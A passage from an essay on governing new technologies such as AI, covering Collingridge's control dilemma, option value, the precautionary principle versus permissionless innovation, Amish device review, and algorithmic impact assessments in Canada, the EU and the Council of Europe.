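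The Flash Crash of 2010 gives this reply some support. As prices fell, an automatic safeguard at a futures exchange stopped trading in a major contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to recover, according to the report by US market regulators. No official could have studied the market and ordered such a pause in time, but people had chosen the rule beforehand, when they had time to think.

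But people can set limits in advance only against dangers they have foreseen, which was Wiener's complaint about failsafe devices. Slow review helps because someone reading the records a week later may find a danger that the limits don't cover. Somebody then has to change the limits, and a study outside software shows how easily that step can be skipped. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and commented on the assistant's mistakes.

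The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that their comments made any difference. A new filter let them choose which conversations to read, which made the work more stimulating but did not remove their doubt. The doubt was well founded, because the team used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students.

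## Weighing consequences before a technology is adopted

A university can update a faulty learning assistant in the middle of a term if somebody acts on the tutors' comments, but a technology is harder to change once a country has rebuilt its schools and banks around it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they foresee them while they can still change the technology, and that they seldom foresee them that early.

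### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies this to AI. By the time people see the need, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted what leaded petrol and mass ownership would do to the air. Today the harms are obvious, but changing cars means changing much else that depends on them.

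People lose the power to change a technology for other reasons too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to groups that grow up around a technology, have an interest in keeping it and obstruct attempts to control it. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also blamed competition, which can lead rivals to perfect one design instead of exploring alternatives, and experts who are too committed to a technology to criticise it. Large scale makes a technology even harder to change. Nuclear power stations, for example, take years to build, cost a great deal before they produce anything and need special infrastructure, so mistakes are slow and expensive to correct.

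Adopting AI can be hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model overnight, but by then its customers may have dismissed the people who used to do the work, or let their skills lapse. Not knowing the risks early on is also a problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

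The dilemma is less absolute than Collingridge made it sound. Croy points out that people could forecast the effects of the electric car in 1990 much better than those of the petrol car in 1908, because they had decades of experience with cars. Similarly, a bank that buys a scoring system today already knows that such systems can discriminate and that clerks may defer to them. It can act on that knowledge while preparing for effects it can't yet foresee.

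### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge thought that predicting a new technology's effects was hopeless, but that controlling the technology was not. He advised making decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can repair that damage soon and at low cost. He considered this rule equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

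A country that generates electricity in many small plants, for example, can abandon a bad design more cheaply than one that relies on a few huge stations. Collingridge also thought that self-fulfilling forecasts could mislead the planners of huge stations. Planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity in case it does. Consumers then use the extra electricity, and the forecast looks right.

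A bank can follow the same advice by introducing its scoring system in one branch, signing a contract it can cancel and keeping staff who can assess applications by hand. In terms of the inequality drawn from Wiener, these measures help people notice trouble sooner, act on it faster or gain more time before the damage becomes irreparable.

All of this costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and Croy's main objection is that Collingridge's theory doesn't show how much to spend. The right amount depends on how likely mistakes are and how much harm they will do, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. Nobody in 1908, for example, could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution from cars. Collingridge anticipated this objection and argued that people can judge flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what will go wrong. The bank can therefore see that a cancellable contract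 is more flexible than a ten-year one, but it needs at least rough probabilities to decide whether the flexibility is worth an extra million pounds.

### The value of waiting

Economists had worked out how to value flexibility six years before Collingridge's book. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, studied choices like whether to develop wild land. People who preserve the land can still build on it later, but they can't restore the wilderness once they have built. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they gain something by keeping the choice open. Option value is this gain from delaying a step that is hard to undo until more is known. Environmental economists often call it quasi-option value, because they use "option value" for a different idea that depends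 on risk aversion. The version used here applies even to someone who cares only about average outcomes.

Suppose a city is considering an AI system that decides on housing benefits. The system has a 70% chance of working well, which would bring the city a gain of 100, and a 30% chance of going badly, which would bring a loss of 150. Delaying the system by a year would reduce either the gain or the loss by 10%.

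| The city's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, with no way back | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Wait a year and learn whether the system works | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |
| Adopt now, with a way back that limits the loss to 20 | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 | 64 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing | 0.9 × 25 | 22.5 |

A conventional cost-benefit study would recommend adopting the system now, because 25 is better than nothing. But a city that waits and learns the truth will adopt the system only if it works, so it never suffers the loss of 150. Waiting is then worth 38 more than the best immediate choice, which is how OECD's *Quasi-option value* measures the gain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares waiting and learning with waiting in ignorance, which puts the gain at 40.5. His comparison makes it clear that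 the city is paying for knowledge. If it learns nothing, it has only postponed the same gamble. (If delay reduced the gains but not the losses, waiting in ignorance would be worth even less, 18.)

Whether the city should wait depends first on whether it can undo its decision. Waiting a year would reduce the expected gain of 70 by a tenth, or 7. With a 30% chance of failure, waiting is worthwhile only if it avoids a loss of more than about 23. If a good exit clause limits the loss to 20, the expected loss is only 6, so in this example adopting now is slightly better than waiting a year for perfect knowledge.

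The choice also depends on how likely the city is to learn the truth by waiting. If adoption can't be reversed, a 7% chance is enough to make waiting better than adopting now. But if the loss from a year's delay were 40% instead of 10%, perhaps because people were losing their homes while applications piled up, the chance would have to be above 37% for waiting to be better.

The probabilities here are invented, and any probabilities for a new technology might be too. The OECD admits that decision-makers facing global warming may not know the probabilities, though it argues that waiting may help them find some. It also warns that waiting can do irreversible damage, since the planet keeps warming while governments gather evidence. Option value may matter less in practice than in theory. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, uncertainty justified more conservation, but ordinary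 questions about what the forests were worth mattered considerably more.

### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The city in the example can learn about the system without using it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed that information about wild land would arrive over time whether or not anyone built on it. Economists who study AI disagree about whether this assumption holds, and their advice on how quickly to adopt AI depends largely on whether they accept it.

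Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that could transform the whole economy but may turn out to be disastrous. Each month without a disaster makes one less likely. If a disaster comes, some industries that have adopted the technology can't give it up. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, for example, that schools might be unable to stop using language models even after finding that the models harmed learning. In the model, the best course is to adopt gradually, starting where the damage would be smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, faster technical progress can be a reason for slower adoption. Companies left to themselves would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage.

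Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harms become visible only in use, so delaying adoption postpones both the benefits and the discovery of any harms. If people can withdraw the technology, it may make sense to adopt it even when they expect it to do more harm than good, because they will learn whether it does and can stop using it. If they can't withdraw it, the case for caution is much stronger, though adopting it on a small scale may still be better than not adopting it at all.

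The city would do well to start small. If it can learn whether the system works only by using it, it could try the system for a year on a tenth of applications. Even if the city can't undo the trial, the expected value is a tenth of 25 plus nine-tenths of 63, or 59.2, which is almost as good as the 63 from learning without using the system. If the system had only a 50% chance of working, adopting it everywhere would lose 25 on average, but the trial would still be worth 38.

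These figures depend on a tenth of the applications revealing as much as all of them would. That is plausible for a fault such as wrongly refusing disabled applicants, which would show up in a reasonably large sample, but much less plausible for harms that appear only when many organisations use the same system. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a flaw in a widely used stock-trading tool. Regulators who wait until they fully understand the damage may be too late to prevent it, and one fund's trial of the tool would probably not have warned them.

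Organisations also have to pay for trials, and they may not want to learn the same things the public wants to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares full deployment, a pilot and waiting from a company's point of view, and concludes that a pilot is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for an investment firm, and his model counts only the adopting company's returns. A company that follows it might end a pilot once it knows the system saves money, before anyone has checked whom the system harms.

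Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, recommend that a regulator cap the scale of a technology and decide how far to raise the cap as evidence arrives, both from use and from the passage of time. They prove that this policy offers the best worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how a company learns or how far its interests differ from society's. The public doesn't lose if the company expands more slowly than the cap allows, because the company probably has a good reason for caution. The proof applies to a technology that is simply good or bad and whose scale nobody can reduce. An AI system may be good for one purpose and bad for another, so a regulator might need many caps.

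Delaying a technology teaches people little unless they use the time for research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a developer of advanced AI that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling. In his scenario, based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new protection. Research would have to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take about 17 months even if the developer used all its computers for safety. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, it would take about 34 months, but the scenario allows only 30 months for development before a rival might catch up. Nobody has measured how productive such research is. A pause also would not remove the danger from models already in use.

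### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is advice for people who face a serious threat but lack the evidence to estimate it well. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. An opinion piece in Business & Finance attributes the principle to the experts who signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the delay to produce knowledge, since they also asked the companies to spend the time developing shared safety rules.

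The weak form rules out a demand for conclusive proof, which can leave a decision to whoever controls the research. Critics complain that this adds almost nothing, since few people think a danger must be certain to deserve attention, but it could have mattered in a case that Genus and Stirling recall. In the 1930s, one leading authority on lead dominated his field, and his findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Under the weak form, officials could have acted without waiting for him to change his mind, though they would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough and how strict to be.

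The strong form of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever proposes an activity. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) states that activities should not proceed when their potential harm to nature is not fully understood. Ben Green proposes a milder version, in which a government agency must justify an algorithm before adopting it. One reason to shift the burden is that a developer knows its system best and can afford to test it. Another is fairness, because the developer will profit from the system, while the people exposed to it often will not and often lack the knowledge or money to test it. Governments already require drug companies to show that new medicines are safe and effective before selling them.

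In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas similarly argued that when a technology might threaten humanity as a whole, people should give a forecast of doom more weight than a forecast of bliss. One reason was that technology takes large steps, whereas evolution can survive its mistakes because its steps are small. Another was that people may choose the first step freely and then be committed to the next. Above all, Jonas thought that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence, though individuals may gamble with what belongs to them. He added that it would be unfair to mock people whose warnings didn't come true, because the warnings may have prevented the disaster.

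Jonas let a forecast of this kind count even without a reliable probability, and this is the weak point of his argument. People can imagine a catastrophe resulting from almost any course of action, including not adopting a technology. A society that delays AI, for example, may lack a medicine that would have stopped a pandemic. Jonas partly anticipated this problem by allowing people to take extreme risks to prevent the worst evils, though not to gain the greatest goods. His rule therefore rules out risking extinction for the sake of abundance, but it doesn't settle a dispute in which each side claims to be preventing a catastrophe.

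The legal scholar Cass Sunstein generalised this problem in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because both regulation and inaction create risks. Delaying an AI system that reads mammograms protects women from its errors, but it also means missing cancers the system would have caught, like the extra ones found in the Swedish screening trial. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice vivid new dangers and overlook harms they have always lived with.

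This is a decisive objection to applying the strong principle to every risk. But Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out conditions under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst case. They must have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. The threats must also be realistic. Breast screening doesn't meet these conditions, because researchers can measure the risks and patients care a great deal about the gains. Wiener's machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons probably meets them.

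### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argued for nearly the opposite presumption in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He wrote that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. In his view, courts, insurers and consumer protection agencies can deal with problems if they arise.

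Collingridge's dilemma gives this view some support. If nobody can foresee a technology's harms, nobody can foresee all its benefits either, and a permit system will block some of them. Permit officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely learns what it lost when they refused a good one. Thierer's chief example is the commercial internet. In the 1990s the American government let companies start online services without its approval, and a planner would not have thought to order many of the most useful ones.

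EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from an American think tank, likewise argues that steering AI is very difficult and risky. It discusses the mechanical telephone switch, which replaced switchboard operators when this was one of the most common jobs for American women. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women who entered the labour market later were no less likely to have jobs, because other kinds of work grew. A regulator who had blocked the mechanical switch to save young women from unemployment would have been acting on a bad forecast. But women who were already operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or have no job ten years later.

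A policy of fixing problems later depends on somebody noticing the victims and having a reason to help them. Courts are of little use to an applicant who never learns that a computer misjudged her, and no company can compensate people for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Dealing with harm afterwards can also discourage innovation. Gans cites a study in which patents for medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of manufacturers' liability.

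Thierer's presumption suits the city if a good exit clause makes adopting the system at once the best choice, but suits it badly if the city couldn't reverse the decision and would learn the truth by waiting a year. Thierer allows exceptions when the danger is serious enough, so his disagreement with moderate supporters of precaution is over who must produce the evidence. If only the developer can produce it, putting the burden of proof on everyone else will often mean that nobody produces the evidence.

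### Anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

Supporters of anticipatory governance try to produce knowledge early instead of arguing over who benefits from ignorance. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, defines the term as a society's capacity to manage new technologies while that is still possible, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). From 2005, he and his colleagues applied the idea in research on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures.

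Researchers began this work while scientists were still choosing materials and designs. They wrote scenarios describing several plausible futures, without claiming to know which would happen, and members of the public discussed them, some in citizen panels. Social scientists and philosophers also joined laboratories, typically for twelve weeks in a programme led by Erik Fisher. They regularly asked the scientists what they were deciding, what alternatives they had and who might be affected. A scientist who hears these questions before ordering a chemical can easily choose a safer one.

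*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) recommends studying early on how a technology might develop without regulation and which rules people would accept. This can go wrong in the way Collingridge feared, because ethical advice may come so early that it is too speculative to rely on, or so late that it can't change much (*Ethics Readiness of Technology*, 2025). It is safer to use scenarios to decide what to test than to decide what to ban.

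Under responsible innovation, the people who run and pay for research have a similar set of tasks. In Genus and Stirling's summary, these people should explore possible effects, invite wider views, reflect on their own purposes, and change the direction or pace of the work in response. Changing the work is the hardest task because it requires someone with the power to stop a project and a definite point at which to use that power.

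Engineers on a British project on cooling the planet wanted to pump water through a hose to a balloon a kilometre up, as a step towards equipment that might one day spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. *Developing a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, 2013) describes how the public funding council made the test conditional on a review. In June 2011 an independent panel asked whether the test was safe and legal, whether the team had explained its purpose clearly and considered future uses, and how the team would find out what the public thought. The panel wanted more work on the wider questions, so the council postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, citing the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that raised a conflict of interest.

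Spraying a little water would have done almost no physical harm, so an advocate of permissionless innovation could say that the review kept engineers from learning something useful without improving safety. The panel's defenders could answer that the test mattered mainly as a first step towards something much larger, and that the review came while it was still easy to stop. Either way, the review had an effect because the council controlled the money. Private AI developers seldom have a funder that sets such conditions, and a review they organise themselves may have no power to stop a project. Laws on impact assessment are meant to provide some of that power.

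Genus and Stirling also criticise responsible innovation for focusing on how to carry out a plan rather than which plan to choose. Organisers often invite the public to comment after others have made the main commitments. Collingridge wanted to involve people who are usually left out of such decisions, but he gave little guidance on how to identify them or make sure anyone listened to them.

### How Amish communities review new devices

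The Amish, a Christian group of around 400,000 people, most of them in the United States, have more practice than almost anyone at deciding which technologies to adopt. Most of their communities accept some devices, refuse others and restrict how people use the rest. Donald Kraybill's *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (revised in 2001) explains how they decide. Each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. Usually somebody starts using a new device, and church leaders may tolerate it for a while and watch how it affects family and community life, which matters more to them than whether it saves work.

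In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly describes Amish men who get a bishop's permission to try something new and agree to give it up if the bishop decides it is doing harm. Communities also revise their decisions. After some families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones, church leaders banned them from homes around 1910, partly because of gossip on shared lines. Members still needed to call doctors and do business, so districts gradually allowed shared telephones in small sheds away from the house, where they didn't interrupt family life.

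The Amish process fits Collingridge's advice because a mistake affects a few dozen families, their neighbours can see it, and a district next door may be trying a different rule. But the process relies on an authority that most societies lack and many would not want. Adults promise at baptism to obey the church, and members may shun those who break the promise. Outsiders have also usually been using a device for years before a bishop considers it, so he knows more about it than its first buyers did.

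Despite these advantages, the process has trouble with some technologies. A community can learn little from one man's telephone about how neighbours will behave once everyone has one. Mobile phones are easy to hide and useful to builders and shopkeepers, and in some districts they spread before the church had reached a decision. Refusing a device also protects a community only from the harm caused by the community's own use of it. A district that bans computers may still have to borrow from a bank that uses one to score its loans.

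## Impact assessments in practice

An impact assessment is a documented pre-deployment study of whom a system may affect, how, and what will be done about it. Laws can require such a study for projects that, unlike the British balloon test, have no funder insisting on a review. Canada has required one for automated decisions in its federal departments since April 2020. The departments publish the results, so outsiders can check how the scoring works.

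### Common steps and their origin

Bernd Stahl and colleagues (2023) reviewed 38 methods for assessing the impacts of AI and found that they had begun to converge, though not on a single structure. Most involve roughly the same steps. For example, a bank assessing its loan-scoring system would describe what the system does and why the bank wants it, then list the people it may affect. For each possible harm, such as refusing reliable borrowers who have short credit histories, it would estimate how likely and how severe it is. It would then choose measures to reduce the harms, perhaps sending doubtful cases to a clerk, and decide whether to go ahead despite the remaining risk. It would publish the assessment and revisit it when the system or its use changed.

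This procedure is modeled on the environmental impact statement. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required American federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The statement must cover alternatives to the plan and any irreversible commitment of resources. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act does not stop an agency from choosing a harmful plan, as long as the decision is informed.

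Environmental impact statements have had influence mainly because other people can use them. In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), the political scientist Serge Taylor argued that the US National Environmental Policy Act worked through the environmental specialists whom agencies had to hire and the outside critics who could take an agency to court over a poor statement. This scrutiny takes time. The White House's Council on Environmental Quality calculated that statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. AI assessments are much quicker, but they often involve no such specialists or lawsuits.

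### Canada's questionnaire

Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it starts using a system to make administrative decisions about clients. According to the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this duty also covers systems that only assist an officer. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses such systems. According to the suggested answers in its *Question Period Note* (2026), its tools never refuse an application, and trained officers make all refusals. The department must still assess those tools, so it cannot avoid the rules by having an officer sign off, as a bank might try to do under the GDPR.

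The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation through consultation and safeguards such as audit trails and bias testing.

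Let *R* be the points for risk and *m* the points for mitigation. The final score is

*R* if *m* is below 80% of its maximum, and 0.85*R* otherwise.

The department divides this score by 169 to find the impact level. Level I (little to no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%. A higher level brings stricter duties. These are the main ones in the directive's 2023 text:

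| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | None required | None required | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
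| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Approval | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, proposed notice and basic training even at Level I. Under the draft, people could override the system's decisions at every level, and departments would have to record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. The government amended the directive in June 2025. The Secretariat's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes only in general terms, as more transparency, more accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

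A single mitigation point can determine whether a project requires human involvement. Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum. That puts it in Level III, where the 2023 rules require a person to make the final decision. If the department earns 62 points for mitigation, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II, where no person has to be involved. With 61 points, the project would get no deduction and stay in Level III.

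Adding up points also lets safe data offset serious harm. A project with the maximum points for impact, type of decision and project risk would have 82 points, or 49%, which is still Level II. A system that could do so much harm would probably use personal information, and so gain points for its data too. But if two systems threatened people equally, a department could still owe more protection to the people affected by the one with more complicated data.

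### A triage of benefit recalculations

One published case shows what a low score leads to. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's unemployment insurance, reviews a claim when it receives new information, such as a corrected record of employment. It has generated about 300,000 of these reviews a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. To reduce the backlog, it trained a random forest, the kind of model used in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, to predict whether each review would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Staff could then close the files with no predicted change and concentrate on the others.

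In Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the project scored 30 points for risk. The assessment used an older questionnaire with a lower maximum score, apparently the 126-point version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. On that scale, 30 points is 24%, which put the project in Level I, three points short of Level II.

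Most of the points had little to do with harm to claimants. Questions about data produced 18 of the 30, including four each for using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other computer systems. The department rated the likely impact on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests as "little to no impact", which added one point for each. It also answered that people claiming unemployment benefits were not particularly vulnerable. It earned 29 of 46 points for mitigation, too few for the deduction.

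Level I required no expert review, notice to claimants, training or special approval, but the department had to publish a general explanation of the system. It also planned random manual checks of the files that the model predicted would not change, and promised to recalculate any claim that a claimant asked about. That promise is less useful without notice, because claimants who don't know that a model helped close their files have little reason to ask.

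The department supported its low rating for economic harm by reporting that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. It acknowledged that the worst case was a person owed a higher benefit whose claim the model marked as unchanged. The 90% figure could mean that nine in ten of the files marked "no change" really needed none. In that case, for every 100,000 files that staff closed, 10,000 would have been closed wrongly, some of them at a claimant's expense. It could also mean that the model recognised nine in ten of the claims that needed no change, which doesn't show how many underpaid people it missed. The department didn't need a reviewer at Level I, though one would surely have asked which meaning was intended.

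A reviewer might have questioned other answers too. The department used the same paragraph about reducing officers' workload in six answers, including those meant to explain why the effects on people's rights and dignity would be small. It reported that the system would interface with other IT systems, but also took a mitigation point for using the information in a closed system with no connection to any other.

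The level can also depend on which version of the questionnaire a department completes. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a very similar triage of employment insurance recalculations, a lower score of 27 led to Level II, probably because that version had a lower maximum score. Claimants in the two cases faced much the same risk, but only the Level II project needed an expert's review.

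### Article 27 and HUDERIA

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess the high-risk systems in the Act's list of uses, except those for critical infrastructure. Other private companies must carry out an assessment only if they use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. A bank must therefore assess its loan-scoring system, but an ordinary private employer need not assess a system that screens job applicants, although that system is also high-risk.

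Before first using the system, the bank must describe

- the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often,
- the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they may suffer,
- how people will oversee the system, and
- what the bank will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain.

The bank may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case or rely on the provider's, but it must update anything that changes. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office has to supply. Public authorities must also register a summary in an EU database, but the bank doesn't have to. Under the 2026 amendment, these duties apply from 2 December 2027.

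Unlike the Canadian questionnaire, an Article 27 assessment produces no score and triggers no extra safeguards. The bank can list serious harms, describe how it plans to deal with them and go ahead without anyone's approval. The regulator will at least have a record of what the bank expected, which would be useful if an applicant later complained of a harm that the bank had predicted and done nothing about.

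HUDERIA is a method for assessing the impact of AI systems from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU. The Council's AI committee adopted it in November 2024 to help governments apply the Council's treaty on AI, which requires them to manage risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, though they may use another method. Assessors first analyse the context to identify what about the system's purpose, design and use could cause harm and whether a fuller study is necessary. They then seek the views of people the system may affect, judge the possible harms and plan how to prevent or repair them. They repeat the work as conditions change.

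Teams using HUDERIA consider how grave each harm is, how many people it could reach, whether it is reversible, and how probable it is. This is closer to Collingridge's advice than a single total is, because an irreversible harm remains visible even when the data is in good order. But the results are less consistent. Two teams could reasonably reach different conclusions about the unemployment system, while two officials who gave the same answers to the Canadian questionnaire would get the same level.

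### Whether assessments change decisions

The Canadian records cannot settle this question. Departments publish the final version of an assessment just before they start using the system, so a project that an assessment stopped would probably leave no published assessment. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary inquiry, lists seven published assessments. These show which systems went ahead, but not how many the department abandoned or redesigned. In a consultation on the directive, outside experts and officials asked the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat to make assessments better and easier to find, and to examine whether the existing requirements worked.

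Audits of compliance elsewhere are discouraging. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in October 2024 that Dutch government bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of the 433 AI systems they had disclosed. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is narrower than an impact assessment, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17.

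The Globe and Mail reported in 2021 that Canada's Department of National Defence had used AI to help evaluate job candidates without completing the required impact assessment. If organisations can ignore this duty with little consequence, those that comply will mostly be the ones that would have been careful anyway.

The clearest case of a city dropping a system is Amsterdam's, which MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described in June 2025. The city had built a model, Smart Check, to choose which welfare applications officials should investigate. Tests showed that the model wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers adjusted its training data. A council representing welfare recipients still objected to the whole idea. The city then tried the model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more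 often, and the city abandoned the project.

Amsterdam's process was much more thorough than filling in a questionnaire, and the decisive evidence came from the trial. The recipients' council had objected earlier, but the work continued. Amsterdam's experience therefore supports including testing in an assessment and giving an official the authority to cancel the project, but it gives little support to relying on a written forecast alone. It also doesn't show that applicants ended up better off, because officials still chose whom to investigate and may be biased themselves.

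### Objections and replies

Organisations that want to use a system usually assess it themselves. Canada uses peer review to check these assessments, and the expert starts by checking whether the department answered the questions accurately. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends choosing someone from outside the department and requires reviewers to disclose conflicts of interest. At Level IV, the experts must write at least two independent reports. However, the department's own score determines whether a review takes place, so a department that underrates its risks and reaches Level I avoids the review that might have corrected the error.

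Even above Level I, the department chooses the reviewer, who may also work for the government. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for a tool that sorts visitor applications includes a review by Shared Services Canada, a federal IT agency. Defenders can argue that a department knows its own system best. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they can with the unemployment assessment, but only mistakes that are visible in the text, and they have no access to the model. An independent office could review a random sample of Level I assessments at modest cost, which would give every department a reason to answer carefully.

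An assessment also cannot list effects that nobody foresees, as Collingridge's dilemma implies. Environmental statements have a mixed record even with fairly well-understood physical effects. Ralf Buckley (1991) compared predictions in Australian statements with what happened later. Their average accuracy was 44%, where 100% is a perfect prediction, and only 33% when the actual impact was worse than predicted. Assessors may also leave out foreseeable effects that they regard as somebody else's responsibility. In May 2025, the US Supreme Court ruled that an agency studying a proposed railway in Utah didn't have to assess the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

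The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat accepts that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development. It takes the usual approach of telling departments to revisit the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. However, if a department doesn't know the answer to a question, it must select the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm. But for questions about risk, the less a department knows about its system's dangers, the safer the system appears. Giving unknown risks the highest score instead would encourage departments to investigate them, though it would also burden harmless projects in their early stages.

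Assessments often come too late to influence the decision to use a system at all. Canadian departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The first version can affect the design, but only the final one has to be public, and by then the department has built or bought the system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. The unemployment assessment dates from the implementation phase, and its account of the alternatives repeats the paragraph about workload. At that stage, a department can still add a spot check or a notice in response to an assessment, which may be worth having, but it has little reason to reconsider whether it needs the model. Publishing the first version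 as well, before the department signs a contract, would let people object while it was still easy to change course.

The people affected by a system may have no part in assessing it. The unemployment project consulted lawyers, privacy staff and other officials, but nobody outside the federal government. A group that advises claimants could have explained why a person might be underpaid without realising it, and asked how such people would know to make an inquiry. In the current questionnaire, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 points for mitigation, and a project needs only 62 for the full deduction, so a department can earn it without consulting anyone.

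Consultation takes time, and the people who attend may not speak for everyone affected. Officials may also invite comments they do not intend to act on. The welfare recipients in Amsterdam were consulted properly and could not stop the project by themselves. But their central objection was that the city should not be treating applicants as suspects, and bias testing could not have settled whether it should.

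## Deciding whether to release an advanced AI model

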